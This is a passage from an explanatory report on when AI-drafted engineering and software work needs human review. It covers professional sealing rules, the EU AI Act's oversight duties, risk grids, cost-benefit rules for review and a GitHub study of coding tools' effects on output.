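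For these reasons, engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Someone who only reviews documents after others have prepared them does not qualify. State rules are similar. According to the North Carolina transport department's summary of that state's rules (NCDOT, 2026), the engineer must have direct control of the work, be able to answer questions about the decisions and accept full responsibility. The last two duties closely resemble LLVM's, but LLVM lets contributors adopt code they had no part in designing, provided they have read and understood it.

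NSPE's ethics board applied the doctrine to AI in Case 24-2, one of five new cases that NSPE (2025) announced. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes the case. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the site's infrastructure. Engineer A was a weak writer, and the mentor who used to review drafts had retired, so Engineer A used one AI tool to draft the report and another, unfamiliar one to draft the plans.

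Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

The board did not object to the use of AI itself. It accepted that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, but criticized Engineer A for omitting citations and uploading the client's data without permission. It found that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge. The board compared a model to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set the constraints, question the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

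The board had applied the same reasoning to older technology. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design if they had directed the work. In 1998 it considered a CD-ROM advertised as letting people who had never designed a highway do so by clicking on "Highways". It found it unethical for an engineer with no experience of such work to offer design services by relying on the CD-ROM.

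Case 24-2 leaves unclear how much an engineer must do before a draft exists. Read strictly, NSPE's definition would rule out an engineer who asks a model for a complete design and then checks every detail, because the engineer took no part in developing it. Yet the board accepted a report that a model had drafted from the client's information after a few prompts, largely because Engineer A had checked it so well. The board was also inconsistent about disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the ethics code, but concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it.

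The doctrine also doesn't cover most programmers, who have no licence and seal nothing. US states commonly exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products, so the braking analysis described earlier would usually need no seal.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies as well as on the person who checks. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

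As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so firms that need the exact dates should check the text in force.

Most drafting help falls outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems, because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. The high-risk categories include safety components in some regulated products, the operation of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, and decisions about workers. A model that drafts code or a beam calculation for an engineer normally fits none of these categories. A model that controls part of a water network could be high-risk, as could one that a company uses to evaluate its programmers.

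### Accountability without time to check

A rule can make someone accountable without giving them time to check. The ethics board acknowledged that Engineer A worked without the mentor's help, but it still held Engineer A responsible for the plans. An employee in that position may know a review is too shallow and sign anyway because the work is due. If an employer asks senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, as Amazon reportedly has, but gives them no extra time to review them, the signature mostly determines who is blamed.

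Contributors who lack time to check everything they generate can submit less. The kernel's guidelines tell them not to submit anything they can't understand and defend. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours to spare, can generate a patch in minutes and needs an hour to read one properly. Without the rule, they could send fifty unread patches, which would take the maintainers fifty hours to review. If they follow the rule, they can send about ten, and will probably discard some of the bad ones first.

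These rules work best for people who are free to hold work back. A volunteer loses little by sending fewer patches, and a licensed engineer who refuses to seal an unchecked drawing can cite a professional code that forbids sealing it. Holding work back is much harder for a programmer whose manager counts merged changes. Neither LLVM's rules nor the kernel's include figures showing that contributors now submit less or check more, and the low use of the Assisted-by tag suggests that many people ignore a rule when nobody can catch them.

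Careful authors miss things too. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and wants contributors to understand their code whatever tools they use, submitted ten patches written with Claude Code. According to Slashdot, the agent wrote the code and tests and reviewed the code under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations run in a particular order.

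## Deciding which outputs must stay advisory

A company with more model-written drafts than its engineers can read has to decide which ones must wait for human review. Recent guidance mostly agrees on which factors matter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists among the traits of a task its criticality (how much harm a failure would do), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the result). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Turning such traits into a decision about a particular tool is the hard part.

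### A grid of autonomy and impact

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) offers engineering firms a grid for deciding which outputs must stay advisory, called the LLM Risk Assessment Framework. An engineer rates a proposed use of a language model on autonomy (how independently the model acts) and impact (how much damage a wrong output could do). The autonomy scale follows the car industry's levels for self-driving.

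| Autonomy level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 0, Assisted | Improves material the engineer supplies and decides nothing |
| 1, Guided | Proposes ideas of its own, and the engineer must approve each action |
| 2, Supervised | Carries out defined tasks while people watch and step in if necessary |
| 3, Fully automated | Acts with no human oversight, and its output takes effect directly |

Impact is low if a mistake would do little harm or people could reverse it. It is medium if the mistake could spread into later steps and indirectly affect cost, quality or safety. It is high if the model handles sensitive or compliance-related data, or directly influences how the product is designed or behaves. Risk rises with both ratings, and oversight becomes stricter as risk rises.

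| Risk | Typical use | Oversight required |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Document search | Ordinary quality management, with a person checking that answers are plausible |
| Low | Summaries, consistency checks | Continuous monitoring and explanations of the output |
| Medium | Generating requirements or test cases | Validation before deployment, and a person who confirms that the output is correct |
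| High | Output that directly sets control logic or test verdicts | Extensive validation, fallback mechanisms, and people able to intervene at all times |

One of their examples is a tool that reads engineering requirements, flags the unclear ones and suggests new wording. The engineer must approve every change, so autonomy is level 1. A bad requirement can mislead the people who design from it, so impact is medium. This combination is low risk on the grid. If the firm let the tool rewrite requirements on its own while an engineer watched, autonomy would rise to level 2, and the use would resemble the automated requirement generation that Otten and colleagues place at medium risk. Since the task largely determines the impact but the firm chooses the autonomy, the firm can also start from the impact and look for the highest autonomy level whose demands it can meet.

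The requirements tool's low risk rating depends on the engineer reading each suggestion. Otten and colleagues reason that the user will notice deviations immediately because they approve every change, but a user who clicks through forty suggestions in ten minutes won't. The grid also doesn't rate the reviewer's competence. In their other example, people without legal training describe a situation and a model decides whether a law applies. Otten and colleagues rate this use as high risk because the model acts alone and overlooking a law could lead to a compliance violation and financial loss. If the model only advised those users, its autonomy rating would drop, but the users still couldn't tell whether it was right.

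The grid also omits exposure, which ISO 26262 includes alongside severity and controllability. A tool that runs once a month therefore gets the same rating as one that runs ten thousand times a day. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. It also calls for approval gates on agents' actions, and for projects to measure how often people override the AI and how long they spend on each decision. These measurements could expose a reviewer who approves everything without checking it, although a low override rate could equally mean that the AI is usually right.

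### Smaller steps that software can check

Engineers can also divide a task so that ordinary software does or checks much of it, leaving fewer of the model's judgements for a person to review. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this at the University of Oldenburg and the car parts maker DENSO in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*. Their task begins when a customer sends a supplier a new version of a specification, which may run to hundreds of pages. Engineers then have to find what changed, update the design and test it again.

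At first, the researchers used a single model call to summarise a section of the new document, find the matching parts of the old one and list the changes. The model invented content and skipped instructions, and a prompt that fixed one fault tended to cause another. Larger models reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

In the revised workflow, software cuts both documents into sections and stores them. For each new section, a model writes a summary that must keep to the original wording, then returns only the numbers of the old sections that look relevant. Software fetches the text of those sections, so the model cannot misquote it. A model then compares the texts and lists each change with word-for-word excerpts as evidence.

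Software tests these outputs against necessary conditions, which any correct answer should meet. An old section that the model marks as relevant should share more vocabulary with the new section than randomly chosen old sections do. If the model labels a requirement as new, the old section should contain nothing very similar. A failed test produces a warning for an engineer, but an answer can pass every test and still be wrong.

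The company's documents are confidential, so Cheng and colleagues report results for a public substitute, versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing how car companies develop their systems. By pooling the suggestions of three small open models, they found 79% of the old sections listed as relevant in an answer key that engineers had revised. Dropping suggestions that failed the vocabulary test raised precision, the share of suggested sections that were relevant, to 87% and lost only a few relevant sections.

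The vocabulary test can remove wrong suggestions, but it can't add missing ones. About a fifth of the relevant sections never reached the comparison step, and an engineer reading the list of changes can't tell from it that any are missing.

The language model updates a design one changed requirement at a time. Software then compiles the updated design model and checks it for faults, such as two sources feeding the same port. Some updates passed these checks, but a small error then appeared in the final file, such as a full stop instead of a double colon. The tool therefore saves the last version that passed and returns to it if the final one fails.

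Parts of this system are in industrial use, and people still give the final safety sign-off. Cheng and colleagues report "substantial efficiency gains" in how quickly engineers review changed requirements, but they give no figures.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a similar division for a tool that turns an industrial shift log into a summary for the next crew. When one prompt produced the whole summary, every output was a valid file, but none contained all the required sections. The team checked each field and found that more than half, such as times and severity ratings, already had a correct value in the log. Software now copies those values, and the model only classifies events and interprets free text. After further repairs, the tool produced complete summaries for all 15 invented test logs. A complete summary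 can still be wrong, but reviewers now know which fields depend on the model's judgement.

Having a model state its confidence can also reduce how much output a person has to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four models on financial documents and estimated how much a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When the models stated no confidence, the reviewer had to check everything, having no basis for skipping any of it. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%, though errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 cases. Having each model also check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but errors then stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 cases.

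### Safety arguments and drug manufacturing

A safety argument is harder to divide into parts that software can check. It explains why a system is acceptably safe and ties each claim to evidence, such as test results. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can help with these arguments and found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument. Six proposed using them to suggest "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. Four proposed using them to translate parts of an argument into formal logic or another form that software can analyze.

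Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the method worked. Some researchers quizzed a model about the notation used in safety arguments, but the answers are in manuals available online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One group gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters. The examples in such tests came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so the models may have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and they left out much of what aviation standards require. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any field.

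Graydon and Lehman also worry about the people who would supervise the model. Checking an argument is a different task from writing one, and they say nobody knows how well people do it. Thinking is the hard part of making a safety argument, and a finished draft makes it more tempting to cut that short. If engineers still do all the thinking, the model saves them only some typing. Graydon and Lehman also say a model should do at least as well as the alternatives, such as giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters. They regard the tools as "experimental" until someone answers these questions.

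Current models would probably do better on the same tests than the models in those studies did, but better scores wouldn't show that engineers can spot what is missing from a fluent argument. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often got safety levels wrong, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to old models.

Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, propose controls under which a language model could make some quality decisions in drug manufacturing itself, such as categorising a customer complaint. The layers cover the input, the reference documents supplied to the model, the choice of model, its fine-tuning, the output, monitoring, and explanations of how it reached each decision. Cases with low confidence go to a person. The manufacturer also gives a sample of cases to both the model and a human assessor and tracks how often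 they agree, rather than relying on a single test before launch. Bechmann and Albrechtsen report no trial of the layers. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency is now reassessing a provision in the EU's draft manufacturing rules that language models should not be used in critical applications.

### When review is worth its cost

A label such as "medium impact" does not establish whether a particular review is worth an engineer's time. For that, a company can use a simple cost rule. Review pays when

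*chance of a serious error × cost of the error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review.*

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a serious error, each such error costs $20,000, a reviewer catches 40% of these errors, and a review costs $50. Reviewing a change then prevents an average loss of 2% × $20,000 × 40% = $160, which is more than the review costs. These numbers are invented, as are those for the two other cases in the table, one with a better model and one with overloaded reviewers.

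| Invented case | Value of a review | Cost of a review | Average loss with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error chance, 40% caught | $160 | $50 | $400 |
| 0.2% error chance, 40% caught | $16 | $50 | $40 |
| 2% error chance, 10% caught | $40 | $50 | $400 |

Review costs more than it saves in both of the added cases, but the company should respond to them differently. With the better model, it can drop review and accept an average loss of $40 per change. With overloaded reviewers, the changes are as dangerous as before, and dropping review would leave an average loss of $400 per change. The company should consider whether such changes are worth releasing, or give reviewers fewer and smaller changes until their catch rate exceeds 12.5%, the break-even point in this example.

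The reviewer's incentives may differ from the company's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a shallow review is a rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. A reviewer who is behind on other work and will never hear about the $20,000 loss has a reason to skim.

The catch rate, treated as fixed so far, depends on how long the reviewer reads. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a steady search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average if there is one, repairing it takes 10, and cleaning up after an error that escapes takes 600. Checking is worthwhile only if the language model's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that level, the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%), which is about 4 minutes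 if 2% of drafts are wrong and 12 minutes if 10% are.

A reviewer who follows this formula lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts whether the model's error rate is 2% or 10%, because the better model's drafts get less checking. Improving the model saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until the drafts are good enough to go unread. The exact result depends on the exponential search, and Lijo finds that it fails under some other assumptions about how people find errors.

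A similar calculation can help a reviewer decide what to read first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily someone could correct it and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of review. The method was tested on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers, but only about 43 were correctable from the available evidence, compared with 102 under the new ranking. However, the new ranking left more of the severe errors unread, including every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because those are hard to correct. Engineers should be careful about copying this ranking, because it does not count the benefit of rejecting an unsafe design when the reviewer doesn't know how to fix it.

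### Mistakes that are permanent or appear late

Reversibility lowers the cost of an error in the cost rule. If a team could undo the bad change in minutes, the cost might fall from $20,000 to $200, and a review would save only $1.60 on average. But undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. A revert restores the old code but not the customer records the new code deleted, and a corrected drawing doesn't repair parts a factory has already machined.

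An approval gate is therefore most useful just before a step that is expensive to undo. An agent could redraw a brake bracket any number of times, provided that an engineer approves the drawing before the company orders the tooling.

Errors that appear late do more damage because people build other work on top of them. They also make errors seem rarer than they are. The 60-day record that Meta's RADAR relies on is long enough for faults that show up within days, but a bracket that cracks after three winters would have a clean record for years. A company that relaxed its approvals because nothing had gone wrong would be relying on a record too short to include the failure. Output whose errors appear late should stay advisory for longer, unless engineers have a test that reveals the failure sooner, such as a fatigue test that applies years of loading in a few weeks.

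### Tests, proofs and second models

Automatic checks affect which outputs must stay advisory because they are easy to repeat. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the rule that a stronger check is worth choosing over a weaker one only if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents.

If tests costing $2 catch half of the serious errors in the first invented case, they save an average of $200 per change, and about 1% of changes still have a serious error when they reach the reviewer. If the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, a review is worth $80. If the reviewer tends to notice the same errors as the tests, and so catches only 20% of the remaining errors, a review is worth $40 and no longer pays for itself.

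Checks are therefore more useful when each finds errors that the others miss. If an agent writes code that handles only British postcodes, it will probably also write a test that uses only British postcodes, and the wrong code will pass. Similarly, a proof can establish that code meets a written specification, but not that the specification describes what the customer needs. Alive2, the tool whose proofs LLVM accepts as evidence, largely avoids this problem because it compares an optimised program with the original, so nobody has to write a separate specification.

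Using a second model doesn't guarantee independence either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the pooled findings of several model reviewers matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

For work that repeats often, a company can find out the chance of an error and the catch rate even if it doesn't know them in advance, so the cost rule doesn't have to rest on a guess. The company only needs to know whether the error rate is above or below the break-even point, which is 0.625% in the first invented case.

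Lijo gives a standard statistical shortcut for this. If a team audits n drafts and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. For a rate of 0.625%, that means about 480 error-free drafts, which would cost $24,000 to audit at $50 each. If the true rate were 0.2%, skipping review would save a net $34 per change, and the savings would cover the cost of the audits after about 700 changes.

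These audits would have to be far more thorough than ordinary reviews, and would probably cost more. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors passes most of the bad drafts as clean, so the company would need about 1,200 clean reviews to reach the same conclusion. It would also have to know the reviewer's catch rate, which is difficult because review records don't include the errors the reviewer missed. The company could estimate the rate by planting known errors, and experiments with engineers have measured some catch rates.

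The company would have to start counting again whenever it changed the model or the kind of task. It should also be wary of using audit records to choose which tasks to trust. In Lijo's example, a model gets every type of task right 80% of the time, and a company audits ten drafts of each type and trusts the types with at least nine successes. Lijo calculates that the company would trust about 38% of the types and believe they were 93% reliable, though their true rate is 80%.

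The objection is much stronger for rare, severe errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mistake in a braking analysis would cost $50 million and a $5,000 review has a 40% chance of catching it. Review breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 4,000. Showing that a model does better than that would take about 12,000 audits that find no errors, and no brake maker produces that many hazard analyses. But the company doesn't need a precise error rate to decide. Review is worth its cost at any rate above 1 in 4,000, and the company has no evidence that the model's rate is lower, so the analysis should stay advisory.

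A company unsure of a model's error rate also has more to lose from trusting the model too much than too little. In Lijo's example, if more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but missed errors lead to an average net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes.

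The cost rule counts only the errors that a review catches, so it leaves out what people learn by reading each other's work. It also can't override a professional duty. A licensed engineer may not seal a drawing without having directed the work behind it, even if a review isn't worth $50 under the rule.

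## An economic model of AI drafting and human review, tested on 100,000 developers

A company can use the cost rule to decide whether a particular review is worth paying for, but not to predict how much more it will produce if models speed up drafting while people review at the same pace. Economists approach that question through the idea of weak links. When every stage of a process is necessary, the stage that doesn't speed up limits output. If a team drafts 10 changes a day and can review 12, faster drafting can add at most two changes a day.

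*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

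### One stage in numbers

In the team example, drafts beyond the twelfth are useless. Extra drafts usually have some value, since a reviewer with more of them can pick the best. Economists often use a formula that covers everything between useless and fully useful:

*Y = (aX^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s*

Y is output, X is the amount of model-drafted work, H is human effort, a is the weight on drafts, between 0 and 1, and s is the elasticity of substitution between drafts and human effort. The formula raises each input to the power r, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/r. When s is below 1, r is negative, so a huge X makes X^r tiny and human effort limits output. Output keeps rising as X grows if s is above 1, because r is then positive.

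Suppose the weights are equal and H stays at 1. X also starts at 1, so Y is 1. With s = 0.25, r is −3, so doubling X raises Y to (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. The table gives Y for other cases.

| Elasticity (s) | Twice the drafts | Ten times the drafts | Unlimited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 4 | 1.48 | 4.94 | No limit |

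Doubling the drafts raises output by 21% at the lowest elasticity and 48% at the highest, but the elasticity matters much more when drafts are very plentiful. At an elasticity of 0.25, a company with ten times the drafts already has nearly all the gain that drafts can provide, and it can raise output much further only through more, or more effective, human effort.

### A chain of stages

The example has one stage, but software passes through several. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models six: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A commit is a saved bundle of related edits, and a release is a version packaged for users. From the second stage on, the previous stage's output replaces X, and H is the work done at the current stage. If human effort at the later stages stays the same, a gain in writing code shrinks at each of them.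 The gain from a tool that helps at a late stage therefore shrinks fewer times before release.

A language model can contribute to the effort at each stage through augmentation, as when autocomplete lets a programmer type less, or through partial automation, in which the model does the task and a person reviews the result. Under partial automation, the usable output is the smaller of what the model produced and what the person had time to review. If an agent writes 30 files and a developer can check five an hour for two hours, 10 files are usable. A better model could increase the number checked per hour, perhaps by writing code that is easier to check. Under full automation, no review is necessary and all 30 files are usable.

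Demirer and colleagues apply this to three generations of tools. Autocomplete only augments the writing of code. Interactive agents, which work while a developer watches, produce code and files and help with commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents, which work on a task alone, produce everything up to and including the pull request.

The model assumes that unreviewed output is worth nothing unless a stage is fully automated. That fits a company with a strict approval gate, but Meta's RADAR has merged more than 300,000 changes with no human reviewer. The researchers did not test the assumption, and the data on public projects do not record whether anyone read the code.

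### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its Copilot tools. They dated each developer's adoption of autocomplete from 2022 subscription records, and of Claude Code from the first edit to CLAUDE.md, a file that holds instructions for the agent. For autonomous agents, they used the labels that the agents put on their own pull requests.

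People often adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, so comparing them with an average developer would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. When they dated adoption from subscriptions, they matched by week and required a commit as well. They used developers from a year earlier because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. Other changes between the two years may therefore look like effects of the tool.

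The researchers divided each developer's weekly output by that person's average before adoption, then compared the adopter's change with that of the matched developer. The results are averages of individual percentage changes, which can differ greatly from the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Less active developers did have much larger percentage gains, with interactive agents raising commits by 217% among the least active quarter and 62% among the most active quarter.

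To check for busy periods that the matching had missed, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, had a brief burst of activity but no clear long-run effect. Adopters of Docker, a tool that packages software to run the same way on any machine, also had a burst, then settled at 23% more commits. Docker is a close comparison for Claude Code because the researchers detected the use of each from a configuration file. Even if the whole Docker effect were bias, interactive agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

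### From lines of code to releases

The table gives the effect of each generation by itself, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
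| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The autonomous agents had no comparison group. Their figures are the agent's output as a share of what the developer produced before adopting the agent. The agents did better on pull requests than on commits, which fits the economic model, since they create pull requests directly.

The study's best-known figures are cumulative sums across the table's columns. Demirer and colleagues report that commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three generations, while projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no group in the data went through all three steps. The 30% for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because the researchers could not isolate their contribution. For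 the first two generations alone, commits still rose much more than releases, by about 145% compared with 30%.

The release figures also cover far fewer people. A percentage change needs a starting value above zero, so the researchers dropped everyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 Claude Code adopters, compared with 17,346 for commits. This excludes developers who published their first release with an agent's help, so the figures may underestimate the effect on releases. The effect also varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 38% among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, who typically used interactive agents too, and by 29% among adopters of Claude Code. For OpenAI's Codex and Copilot's interactive agent, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

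### How much the 0.25 depends on lines of code

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the effects of autocomplete alone, because autocomplete acts only on the first stage. They entered the 228% rise in lines of code into the model and, keeping the weight and elasticity the same at every stage, looked for the values that best reproduced the other five effects. The best fit was a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output and an elasticity of 0.25. The weight determines how fast the gain fades. The elasticity determines where it fades, and when the elasticity is low, most of the loss comes at the first step.

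| Measure | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted by the model | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | (starting value) | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +12% |

The predictions in the table follow from the published formula. Their apparently good fit depends almost entirely on the drop from lines to files. If the same fitting method starts from files instead, elasticities of 0.25, 1 and 4 all match the remaining autocomplete figures about equally well. The main evidence for a low elasticity is therefore that developers changed far more lines without changing proportionally more files. That may have little to do with review, which mostly happens later, at the pull request.

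The Docker column raises another doubt. Docker's effects on files, pull requests and releases are larger than autocomplete's, so Demirer and colleagues' statement that non-AI products have much smaller effects than AI tools at every stage holds for interactive agents but not for autocomplete. Docker's effects also fade in much the same way as autocomplete's, so a steep fall from lines to releases may be what these measures produce whenever developers begin a new burst of work. The comparison is not perfectly clean, though, because the Docker adopters started using it in 2025, when some of them were probably using coding agents too.

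The autocomplete effect on commits has better support. Demirer and colleagues cite field experiments in which autocomplete raised productivity by about 26%, reasonably close to their own estimate of 36%. Those experiments don't confirm the 228% rise in lines of code, which matters most for the elasticity.

The pattern also disappears among the busiest developers. The researchers ranked developers on each measure. In the top tenth for each, interactive agents changed lines of code by −3%, commits by +12%, pull requests by +9% and releases by −1%. The amount of code did not surge, so later stages had no surge to hold back. A company whose engineers already write code all day may resemble this group more than it resembles the average GitHub user.

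Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and treat the 0.25 as suggestive. They did not measure human effort at any stage, and assumed it stayed fixed to keep the model tractable. When they used the fitted values to predict the effects of interactive agents, the predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low. With those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, less than half of the measured 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to agents also helping at later stages, but a higher elasticity for agents could produce the same result, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

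Microsoft, which supplied the usage data, owns GitHub and sells Copilot. According to the title page of the working paper by Demirer and colleagues, at least one of them has disclosed potentially relevant relationships, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in four app marketplaces. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, then the number rose to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the monthly number of new apps declined for a long time, reaching about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

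Total use of new apps did not rise, even though more were released. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the additional apps are mostly reaching no one is a little too strong for Apple's store. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least 10 ratings rose by a third. Ratings are also a poor measure of an app's value to the people who use it, and the marketplaces exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit of coding agents might be. These are trends over time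 without a comparison group, so they can't establish that agents caused the increase in apps.

### Low-value code and weak demand

A shortage of reviewers would produce a gap between code and releases, but so would a large amount of code that was never worth releasing. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes colleagues generating software they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code adds to the count of lines and commits, but more review would not turn it into a product.

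Demand can also limit releases. Users of a stable code library may not want a new version every week. A maintainer who publishes monthly could put twice as many features into each release, and the study's measure would not change. The study counts how many of a developer's recent projects had a release in a given week, so it also misses any further releases of the same project that week. In the app stores, demand may be the tighter limit, since people's attention doesn't grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

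What a company should do depends on the explanation. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving resources to the end of the process, where people merge, release and maintain software. This is good advice if those stages are the bottleneck. If the extra code has little value, the company would be paying more people to process work it should not have started. A review bottleneck should make pull requests wait longer. The GitHub study did not examine waiting times, but research on firms' own records has measured review delays and staffing directly.

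### Whether the limit will last

Better models could loosen the limit even if the elasticity stays at 0.25. In Demirer and colleagues' economic model, cleaner drafts let a person review more work per hour, which has the same effect as adding reviewers. If software takes over a stage completely, human effort no longer limits that stage. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the main benefit of past automation came from shifting tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects the remaining tasks to be automated sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and therefore predicts annual economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario they consider.

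Models of AI-driven growth use higher elasticities between tasks, from 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labor across whole economies, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). With equal weights, unlimited drafts can add at most 26% at an elasticity of 0.25 and at most 100% at 0.5.

Kwa applied the same type of formula to Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has sped up nothing else, and that they divide their time sensibly. If coding and other work were poor substitutes, researchers would have moved most of their time to the other work, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could explain the eightfold increase. At an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's equations imply that coding became about 270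 times faster and takes less than 2% of researchers' time. At 0.5, coding would be 23 times faster and take 17% of their time. Kwa finds anything more extreme than the second result implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

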